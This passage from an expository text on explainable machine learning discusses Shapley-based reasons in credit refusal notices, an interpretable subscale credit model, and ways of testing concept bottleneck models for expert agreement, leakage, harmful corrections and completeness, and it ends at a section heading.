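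Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to divide up the score. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, use a method called Baseline Shapley:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would accept.
2. Calculate how much higher the declined applicant's log-odds of default are.
3. Start from the reference applicant's file and replace its values with the declined applicant's, one group of fields at a time. Record how much each replacement changes the log-odds.
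4. Average each group's change over every possible order of replacement.

The averages add up to the whole difference in log-odds. The method is closely related to SHAP, but it compares the applicant with one reference file instead of an average over many.

Nair and colleagues tested this on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten data fields. Several fields measured nearly the same thing, so replacing them one at a time can create impossible files, such as one with accounts past due in the last six months but none in the last twelve. Nobody knows whether the model's output for such a file means anything. Nair and colleagues therefore merged the ten fields into five groups and replaced each group as a whole. The table shows how much each group added to the log-odds of two declined applicants.

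| Group | Applicant with a 29% risk of default | Applicant with an 86% risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Grouping changes which reasons the second applicant would see. Before grouping, the two largest contributions are the number of accounts past due (1.850) and the amount past due (1.712), so a notice with two reasons would describe the same problem twice. Grouping makes the applicant's short credit history the second reason.

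A lender can't get these figures by explaining each field separately and adding up the results. The first applicant's two inquiry fields contribute 1.010 and 0.186 separately, or 1.196 in total, but 1.173 as a group. The difference is small here but can be larger when fields interact strongly in a model.

Unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, these groups need no labels and no detector. The formula-based variables for anonymised payments don't need them either, but the groups are even simpler, because "credit inquiries" is just a name for two fields and the underlying credit model doesn't have to calculate anything called "inquiries".

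The name can still be too vague. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo method, and Burakov put credit limit, balance and utilisation in one group because any two of them determine the third. If this group counts against an applicant, the result doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. Someone still has to check the file to decide which reason to give in the notice.

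### When two reasons count only together

Shanklin and colleagues show that the method can leave out the problems most worth correcting. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

Suppose the method replaces credit history before utilisation. Credit history then adds nothing, because utilisation is still at the reference level, and replacing utilisation adds 4. In the opposite order, credit history adds the 4. Averaged over the two orders, each adds 2.

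| Factor | Share of the difference | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of those. If the utilisation figure in the credit file was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

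Shanklin and colleagues keep credit history and utilisation separate. If the lender treated them as one reason, such as "high credit use with a short credit history", the method would replace them together and give the pair the full 4. The combined reason would then rank first, ahead of delinquency at 3 and inquiries at 2.5. The notice would name the combined reason and delinquency, so the applicant would know to check the utilisation figure.

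A lender would have to know about the interaction to do this. Nair and colleagues group fields that measure similar things, which would put credit history and utilisation in different groups. The right group depends on how the model behaves, so domain knowledge alone might not reveal it.

Lenders could also misuse grouping to move reasons up or down the list. If the lender merged delinquency and inquiries into "recent credit problems", that reason would get 5.5 and rank first. Merging harmful factors always makes a larger reason in an example like this. The requirement to be specific should limit this misuse, since a very broad reason tells the applicant little.

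Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor seems to matter. Baseline Shapley at least attributes half of the penalty to each factor.

Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, but neither the regulation nor the official interpretation explains how to count an effect that two factors produce together, so the law doesn't settle which ranking is right. Dividing the effect equally makes sense if a notice is supposed to assign responsibility for the score, but less sense if it is supposed to help people find errors and improve their applications.

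### A credit model built from subscales

Nair and colleagues group the fields only when explaining a decision. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) makes the groups part of the model. The model was an entry in FICO's public competition for explainable ways to predict default. FICO also asked for monotonic constraints on several fields, meaning that predicted risk could move in only one direction as a field's value rose.

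The data covered about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. Each application had 23 fields from the applicant's credit file and a record of whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen and colleagues sorted the fields into ten subscales themselves, using the descriptions that came with the data. "Trade open time", for example, contains three fields about how long the applicant has had credit accounts. The subscales would be better evidence of domain knowledge if credit specialists had chosen or checked them.

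Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give a fuller account of the model, which works in three steps:

1. It divides each field into intervals and gives each interval a number of points. For the "external risk estimate", where higher values are better, a value below 64 gets 1.80 points, 64 to 70 gets 1.02, and 81 or above gets −1.09. The training procedure allows points to change only in the expected direction.
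2. Each subscale adds up the points from its own fields and converts the total into a probability of default.
3. The model combines the ten probabilities into a final one.

The last step uses this formula:

log-odds of default = b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀

Each r is the probability from one subscale, each α is its weight, and b is a constant. No weight can be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale cannot lower the final risk.

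This model resembles a concept bottleneck model with ten concepts, since its final formula receives only the subscale values, but each subscale learned directly from who had defaulted, without concept labels. The "delinquency" value is therefore the risk of default predicted from the delinquency fields, not a measure of how delinquent someone has been.

The table compares the model with some of the alternatives.

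| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten subscales, with monotonic constraints | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| No subscales, with monotonic constraints | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Two-layer neural network, using the same intervals | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, using the same intervals | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, using the original fields | 70.9% | 0.782 |

The subscales and constraints did not reduce accuracy, but they didn't improve it much either. Most of the gain over XGBoost on the original fields seems to come from the intervals. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a simple model could do so well because all 23 fields were meaningful summaries before training, and most algorithms perform about equally well on data like that. A lender that works from raw bank transactions may have to give up more accuracy.

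For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk, the model's two most important subscales were delinquency and trade open time. It then listed the two most important factors within each. Two of these four reasons were "average months in file is 48 or less" and "average months in file is 69 or less". The second is redundant because any average of 48 or less is also 69 or less. A lender would need to remove such repetition before sending a notice.

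The external risk estimate is a more serious problem. It summarizes other risk indicators and has a subscale to itself. An applicant told that their "external risk estimate" was too low learns only that another score was also bad.

Nair and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues about monotonic constraints but object to models that use intervals. An applicant whose external estimate is 70 gets 0.75 more points of risk than one whose estimate is 71, while estimates of 64 and 70 count the same. If two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of a step and only one gets the loan, the lender will struggle to justify the difference. Smooth curves avoid this problem, but a table of points is easier to read.

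The main argument for the constraints is that a model without them could produce unreasonable grounds for refusing credit. It might rate someone as riskier because they have a *longer* credit history, and the lender would then have to put this in the notice. Nair and colleagues constrained six of their ten fields on the advice of subject-matter experts. The constrained network had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, against 0.787 without constraints. This is weak evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers had also simulated how the fields related to default, and a constraint helps only if the expected direction is right.

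FICO's own experts evaluated the model, and the company then gave it a special award. The researchers did not test whether loan officers made better decisions with it or whether applicants understood its reasons.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Every reason based on a shortfall depends on a comparison, and the CFPB's interpretation suggests two. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

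Nair and colleagues used a much stronger applicant as the reference in their example, with favourable values on every field and a 1.6% risk of default. The cutoff for approval was 25%, and the first declined applicant in the table above had a risk of 29.4%. In log-odds, that applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22 but differed from the reference by 3.24. The explanation therefore mostly describes how the declined applicant differs from an excellent one. It lists credit age first, which the applicant can't change quickly, although fewer recent inquiries would probably have been enough to get the card.

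For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cutoff. Nair and colleagues also consider the closest possible reference, which is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. They warn that the model's estimate of the cutoff is uncertain, and that a different reference for every applicant would be harder to explain to customers.

Limiting the comparison to applicants near the cutoff still leaves many possible comparison groups. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files with six groups of fields and trained a model that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations by comparing each declined applicant with 50 people who had just passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those whose files were most similar to the applicant's according to the model.

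Changing the comparison group gave 32% of declined applicants a different main reason. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed the main reason for only about 7%. A lender could therefore work hard to improve its model and still affect the notices less than it would by changing the comparison group.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of their available credit:

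| | 50 random near-passing applicants | 50 similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an account at least 30 days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |

When the applicant was compared with the random group, the main problem was delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, so delinquency explained less of the difference and revolving credit ranked first. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but both explanations are arithmetically correct.

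The same applicant had held credit for more than 24 years, yet the length of their history raised their risk by 0.40 compared with the random group. This happened because the researchers had designed the simulation to make newer files safer when utilisation was high. A monotonic constraint would have kept this strange reason out of the notice, but also have stopped the model from learning a relationship that was true in the simulated data.

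The two comparison groups are useful for different things. The similar group shows how other people with missed payments still passed, which could help the applicant next time. But comparing the applicant with this group makes the missed payments look less important, and an applicant is entitled to know if missed payments counted most against them. Barocas and colleagues make a related distinction between justifying a decision and advising someone on how to get a better one.

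For a legal notice, the random group seems safer because it is closer to the CFPB's first suggested method. A comparison that changes the main reason for a third of applicants may not count as giving "substantially similar" results, although the official interpretation doesn't discuss this kind of explanation. Nobody in the study compared either set of reasons with notices from real lenders.

Barocas and colleagues worry that choosing what to disclose gives lenders power they could use for their own benefit. Here, a lender could try several groupings and comparison groups and keep whichever produced the least embarrassing reasons. This would be harder if lenders had to make both choices before generating any notices and record why they made them.

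## Checking that a model means by a concept what experts mean

Unlike a credit reason such as "credit inquiries", a concept such as "streaks" needs a detector, and the detector may attach the name to something else. Developers often address this worry with a single number, the average accuracy of the concept detector, but there are really four questions here, and each needs its own test:

1. *Do experts agree on the label?* Ask two or more specialists to label the same cases independently, and compare their answers for each concept.
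2. *Does the detector find the concept?* Compare its output with the experts' labels, one concept at a time.
3. *Does the detector respond to the right evidence?* Cover the part of the image that shows the concept and see whether the output changes. Then change something else and see whether it stays the same.
4. *Does the output use only the concept's meaning?* Find out whether the concept's numerical value still helps to predict the outcome once the correct label is known.

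### Agreement between experts

If two dermatologists often disagree about whether a lesion has streaks, the model has no single meaning of "streaks" to learn. A detector trained on one dermatologist's labels may copy that person's labeling habits, and some of its apparent errors may be cases where a colleague would have agreed with its output.

The 94% agreement on SkinCon's labels is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts absent concepts, two annotators who each marked three of the 48 concepts at random would agree about 88% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.5. This rough estimate also pools all 48 concepts, so high agreement on terms with a measurable definition, such as "nodule", could hide much worse agreement on vaguer ones.

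Even this calculation is impossible for most features in the knee X-ray data, because only one reader recorded them. A model that reproduces those labels matches one radiologist's judgments. Agreement can also differ widely between concepts. Kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 across Blake and colleagues' five conditions.

When experts often disagree about whether a concept is present, developers can define it more precisely, or record the share of experts who saw it instead of forcing a yes-or-no label. Either is better than training on one person's labels and reporting the result as agreement with experts.

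### Detection of each concept

An average can hide the concepts that a model detects badly. JOEL's mean AUC across concepts is 0.61, but its AUC for customer history is 0.33. An analyst deciding whether to trust JOEL's output on a customer's history therefore needs the AUC for that concept.

Accuracy is especially misleading for rare concepts, because a detector that never reports them is nearly always right. AUC avoids this problem, but it measures only how well a detector ranks cases. A clinic also needs to know how often the detector misses a concept that is present and how often it raises a false alarm at the threshold the clinic uses.

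A model's accuracy on the final outcome is an even worse guide to whether its concepts match what experts mean. The best evidence comes from models that learned their concepts from machine-made labels.

### Labels from vision-language models

Expert labels are expensive, so some developers get them from a vision-language model, which can judge whether an image matches a written description. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with manual ones on three image collections:

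- *Shapes:* computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as an object's colour. The task is to say whether the scene contains a red pill.
- *Faces:* photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as glasses and hair colour. The task is to predict the person's recorded gender.
- *Birds:* the collection of 200 species that Koh and colleagues used, with 112 concepts.

The table shows the precision and recall of the labels from three vision-language models. Precision falls when a model reports concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present. Every model received the same list of concepts, so none had the advantage of a better vocabulary.

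| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO labelled birds very well, but its precision on shapes was only 0.18. The low score is surprising because colours and simple objects should be the easiest concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included few computer-generated scenes like those used for shapes. Medical scans also differ from ordinary photographs, which may be why matching images to concept names worked no better than guessing on mammograms and lung scans.

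Debole and colleagues then tested concept bottleneck models built with each kind of label. Each cell in the table below gives the F1 score for the outcome, followed by the mean AUC for the concepts, measured against the manual labels. Two of the designs use CLIP in different ways.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
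| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

(Many of the concept scores are far below 0.5, so it is safer to compare them with one another than to read each as an ordinary AUC.)

On faces, all the machine-labelled models predicted the outcome at least as well as the manually labelled model, even though their concepts were much worse. The label-free model also came close to the manually labelled one on shapes and birds. A developer who checked only how well the models predicted outcomes would have no reason to pay for manual labels.

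This can happen because the outcome predictor needs values that differ between outcomes, whether or not they match their names. If the "necktie" value tends to be higher for men for any reason, it helps predict gender even when nobody in the picture is wearing a tie.

The study included no medical images, and its vision-language models were small by current standards. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might label concepts better, so the gap in concept quality may well have narrowed. Even with a better labelling model, outcome accuracy would be no more reliable as a test of concepts.

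### Whether the detector looks in the right place

A detector can report the correct concept for the wrong reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes two attempts to check for this. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues' heat maps for individual concepts showed that the detectors also responded to irrelevant areas such as the background. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the problem appeared with independent, sequential and joint training. Heat maps are hard to interpret, so this would be weak evidence by itself.

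In a more direct test, Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that contained a concept and ran the models again. The models still produced values for concepts that were completely hidden.

Inferring a hidden feature can be reasonable. Anyone who sees a crow's head can safely guess that its wings are black, but an explanation that lists "black wings" then presents this guess as an observation. A dermatologist who reads "streaks: present" will assume that the model found streaks at the edge of the lesion. If the model instead recognised a probable melanoma and inferred from that diagnosis that streaks were likely, the concept adds no evidence for the diagnosis.

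To cover the right area of a skin image, someone would have to outline each feature, which takes more work than marking it present or absent. But even a few dozen outlined cases per concept could reveal that a detector ignores the feature.

### Entangled concepts

Concepts become entangled when the value for one also carries information about another. Sinha and Zhang point out that ordinary concept bottleneck models treat concepts as independent, although related concepts often aren't.

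To measure entanglement, Debole and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the manual labels from a detector's values, and recorded how much each value contributed to recovering each label. For a given value, let P₁ to Pₖ be the shares of its contribution that go to each of the k labels. Its disentanglement score is:

1 + P₁ logₖ P₁ + P₂ logₖ P₂ + … + Pₖ logₖ Pₖ

With two concepts, a "streaks" value that helps recover only the "streaks" label scores 1. If 10% of its contribution goes to "irregular network" instead, the score falls to 0.53, and an even split scores 0.

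Models trained on manual labels had average scores of 0.99 for shapes, 0.74 for faces and 0.75 for birds. Those that relied on machine-made labels scored between 0.18 and 0.60. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Debole, Passerini and colleagues found that the face concepts "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were highly entangled in the model trained on LLaVA's labels. Both are strong clues to gender, which the model had to predict, so mixing other information into them may not have lowered its outcome score.

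A perfect disentanglement score is the wrong target for most medical concepts. Bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space both accompany arthritis, so even flawless labels for them would be related. Debole and colleagues therefore also used the oracle impurity score, which measures how far the relations between a model's concepts depart from those in the manual labels. This measure suits medicine better because it doesn't penalise a model for learning that two findings really occur together. The best score is 0, and the models with manual labels scored 0.08 to 0.13, while the others scored 0.10 to 0.20.

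### How a concept's value can leak the outcome

Suppose 100 lesions have streaks, as dermatologists agree, and 50 of them are melanomas. A detector gives each lesion a value above 0.5, so it correctly reports streaks every time. But it gives 0.9 to 50 lesions, 40 of which are melanomas, and 0.6 to the other 50, only 10 of which are melanomas.

When streaks are present, the chance of melanoma is 50%, but knowing the detector's value changes it to 80% or 20%. An outcome predictor that receives these values will use the extra information, which is called leakage because it isn't part of what "streaks" means.

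The extra information could be reasonable, for example if the detector gives higher values to more prominent streaks. But it might instead give higher values to photographs from a specialist cancer clinic, where melanomas are more common. The doctor can't tell which is happening, because the explanation reads "streaks: present" in both cases.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that the detector's values remove once the correct concept labels are known:

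leakage = H(outcome | labels) − H(outcome | labels and detector's values)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the streaks example, the labels alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Adding the detector's values reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits. If every lesion with streaks had received the same value, the leakage would be zero.

In real data, the probabilities are unknown, so Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the outcome and compare their errors. One classifier uses the labels alone, and the other uses the labels and the detector's values. To test the method, they generated artificial data with five possible outcomes and 30 levels of leakage.

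The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, especially in large datasets with little noise. Of the three kinds of classifier tested, XGBoost gave the most reliable estimates. Estimates were usually higher with 50 concepts than with 200, possibly because a smaller set leaves more information for the concept values to leak. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible in theory and shows how rough they can be. A first check on jointly trained bottleneck models also gave the expected pattern, but the measure still needs testing on real data. A dermatology dataset of about a thousand cases could easily be too small for a stable result.

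Debole and colleagues measured leakage differently, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. If a detector's values for these concepts predict the outcome better than the correct labels do, the values must contain extra information about the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the face model scored 0.41 with manual labels and 0.99 with LLaVA's labels. On birds, however, the model with manual labels leaked the most, scoring 0.10 against 0.01 or 0.02 for the others, so expert labels don't prevent leakage by themselves.

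Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the outcome predictor receives it would remove the leak in the streaks example. According to Makonnen and colleagues, however, earlier work found that rounding weakens leakage but does not eliminate it. For instance, a detector could learn to report "absent" for some harmless lesions that have streaks.

### The claim that there was never a bottleneck

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the models' design. Training optimizes each value to predict its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. In the extreme case, a single value could encode the entire image and still predict its concept.

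In one experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, models had to identify the shape of an object in a computer-generated scene using concepts only weakly related to shape. A standard concept bottleneck model was right every time. When the researchers forced the concept values to carry almost no information beyond the concepts themselves, accuracy fell to about 30%. Most of the standard model's success had therefore come from information that its concepts don't contain. Its concept values also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which didn't help with the task.

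Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty during training. The penalty pulls a concept's raw score (not its probability) towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and grows with the square of the distance from the target. If all lesions with streaks have nearly the same score, that score can't also separate melanomas from moles. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

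The table shows what happened as Almudévar and colleagues strengthened the penalty. "Leaked" is the average proportion by which the concept values reduced uncertainty about other relevant properties, such as the colour of the floor and walls.

| Penalty | Shapes: leaked | Shapes: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
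| Medium | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

With the low penalty, measured leakage on shapes was only 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. It must have been using information from outside the concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. On birds, even the high penalty removed only about a third of the measured leakage, and the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the change. The concept detectors' accuracy on birds stayed between 95.8% and 96.3% throughout, so checking whether the concepts were correct would not have revealed the leakage.

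Leakage also affects interventions. When a doctor confirms that a concept is present, the software has to turn "present" into a number, commonly one near the top of the range seen in training. In the streaks example, confirming a finding with a value of 0.6 might change it to 0.9 and raise the estimated chance of melanoma from 20% to 80%, even though the doctor only agreed with the model. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts sometimes made standard models less accurate, while their minimal models generally improved more with correction.

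Galliamov and colleagues also penalise excess information, but they limit everything that the concept layer retains about the input. This raised accuracy on birds for every model they tried, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for one jointly trained model. Several models got slightly worse on a collection of animal photographs, although Galliamov and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The penalty applies to legitimate information about a concept too, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the concepts have become purer.

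Other designs may have a more basic problem. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a "linearity problem" that causes recent models to bypass their concepts entirely.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. He says most real concept sets leave out something that matters for the outcome, so a model that uses only its concepts will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. He would rather control the extra information than remove it. His definition of "leakage" is broader than most and includes side channels.

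He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the extra information covers everything in the input that helps to predict the outcome and that the concepts leave out.
- *Localisation:* what the model knows about a concept, as far as it matters for the outcome, stays in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept.

To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the outcome after every concept has been set to its correct value. This trains the outcome predictor to use corrections.

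He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the usual concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the new loss and a side channel of 500 extra values identified 73.3% and detected the concepts about as well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). Corrections improved its predictions too.

He also compared how the two models used their concepts by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the new loss, the model with the side channel shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

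This is good evidence that extra information needn't ruin corrections or distort the weights on the concepts. It is less convincing as a defence of the explanations, because a user still can't tell what the 500 extra values contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong if the model is strict, because even a mistaken prediction follows entirely from the concepts shown to the user.

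He also sets aside the risk that leakage lets in shortcuts, which he considers a legitimate concern but one common to all neural networks. He accepts that leakage can badly affect corrections under distribution shift, the subject of *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, on which he was the lead author. These objections may be the most important ones for a hospital that plans to use a model on new scanners or new patients.

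The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga's main example keeps the extra information in a separate channel, and Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar design for future work, with strict concept values and one additional variable for everything else. Neither design would let the value called "streaks" contain hidden information about the diagnosis. A separate channel also makes it possible to tell the doctor how much of a prediction came from outside the named concepts.

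### Corrections that make a prediction worse

Benign leakage needed a stronger definition. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding. The outcome predictor learns to combine the detector's values, including its usual mistakes, with the side channel. A correction changes the concept value but leaves the side channel unchanged, and the predictor may predict poorly from the new combination.

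Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed loss covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but doctors are more likely to correct one or two. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one, in 512 random orders.

With his loss, the models were slightly better after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the average prediction was at some point worse than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increased the error. This reduced the share to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by more than 90%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

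Most of the remaining harm was small, and the test used bird photographs, with corrections taken from the dataset. Still, a model that gets worse when an expert corrects a mistake is not using the concept as the expert does. Developers of medical models could run the same test before release by correcting one or two concepts at a time on cases that specialists have labelled and counting how often the diagnosis gets worse.

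## When the set of concepts is incomplete

A model can detect every concept on its list correctly and still make a wrong prediction because the list leaves something out. If a melanoma has neither streaks nor an irregular network, a dermatologist who checks the two values in the invented melanoma model will find nothing to correct. A concept set is complete if it contains all the information the input has about the outcome. Many real sets are probably incomplete. The concept bank for anonymised card payments, for example, did only about half as well as eight raw data fields.

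### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a score for a network that someone has already trained. They first measure how close the network's internal state is to each concept. A small second network then tries to rebuild the internal state from those concept values alone, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from the rebuilt state. The score compares the two accuracies:

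completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, the original network is right 90% of the time, and predictions made from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time. The completeness score is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

A list of important concepts may be incomplete. Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still explain little of what a network does. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess, so leaving out a single concept lowers the completeness score from 1 to 0. In other cases, a concept can be left out without any loss, as with some of the 48 skin terms that Wermelinger and colleagues could remove.

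Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define incompleteness as an error instead. It is the smallest typical difference (root mean square error) between the network's output and anything that could be calculated from the concepts. They prove that it can't exceed

L × (error in rebuilding the internal state from the concepts)

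where L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the internal state. If L is 3 and the rebuilding error is 0.02, the concepts miss at most 0.06 of the output. The guarantee works in one direction only. A large rebuilding error doesn't prove that the concepts are incomplete, because the lost details may have no effect on the output.

Both measures use the network as the standard, which can be misleading. A medically sound concept set will look incomplete if the network relies on a hospital's scanner, and a poor set will look better than it is if the concept values contain leakage.

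A simpler check is to train a predictor on the correct concept labels and measure how well it predicts the outcome. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this as an indication of completeness. If the correct labels predict the outcome well but the finished model doesn't, the fault is probably in the concept detectors. If the correct labels also predict it badly, either the list of concepts is too short or the outcome predictor is too simple to combine them.

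### Unlisted, too coarse or undetectable

Information can be missing even when the list seems to include the relevant concept. "Pigment network" is too coarse if the model records only whether a network is present, because a typical network suggests a harmless mole and an atypical one suggests melanoma. Even a precisely defined concept can be undetectable if the image is too small or blurred.

If the detector misses a listed concept, a doctor can correct the model by supplying the value from a sharper image or an examination of the patient. But the doctor can't enter a sign that the model has no concept for, such as the abnormal windpipe that most clinicians would leave off a list for chronic lung disease. A coarse concept is nearly as bad, since the doctor can confirm "pigment network: present" but can't say that it is atypical.

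Researchers can rarely tell from real datasets which of these problems a model has, because nobody knows the full list of relevant concepts. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built an artificial task and wrote its rule themselves.

### The robot benchmark

The task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 robots, which differ in nine body parts. Feet are either pointy or flat, but each kind comes in five shapes. The rule gives every robot a score:

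score = 6 × (number of the five features below) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

The five features are a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. A robot with a positive score has at least an 89% probability of being a Glorp, and usually above 99%. For example, a robot with two of the five features and neither knees nor elbows scores 3.5 if its feet are pointy and −4.5 if they are flat, so the shape of its feet determines its type.

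The models trained on 3,800 pictures containing only six of the ten foot shapes. They were then tested on 10,000 pictures in which all ten were equally common. Skirzyński and colleagues compared five concept sets:

- *True concepts:* seven concepts from the rule, with feet recorded as pointy or flat.
- *Listed from the sample:* the same set, but with "pointy feet" replaced by the six foot shapes that an annotator would have seen in the training pictures. This makes 12 concepts.
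- *Machine-labelled:* the same 12 concepts, labelled by CLIP, the model that matches images with text.
- *Machine-written:* 12 concepts proposed by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- *Machine-picked words:* 12 single words ranked by CLIP.

They trained four designs on each set. One was a standard concept bottleneck model (for the machine-made sets, a version that needs no human labels). The other three can pass on more than a yes or no for each concept. CEM gives each concept a list of learned numbers, ProbCBM represents each concept as a range of possible values, and ECBM learns the picture, concepts and outcome together. The black box, an ordinary network with no concepts, was right 88% of the time.

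The table shows each design's accuracy before and after perfect corrections. A program chose which robots to correct by estimating whether a correction was likely to change the answer, then replaced all their concept values with the correct ones.

| Concept set | Standard | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
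| Listed from the sample | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Machine-written | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
| Machine-picked words | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

### What a correction can and can't supply

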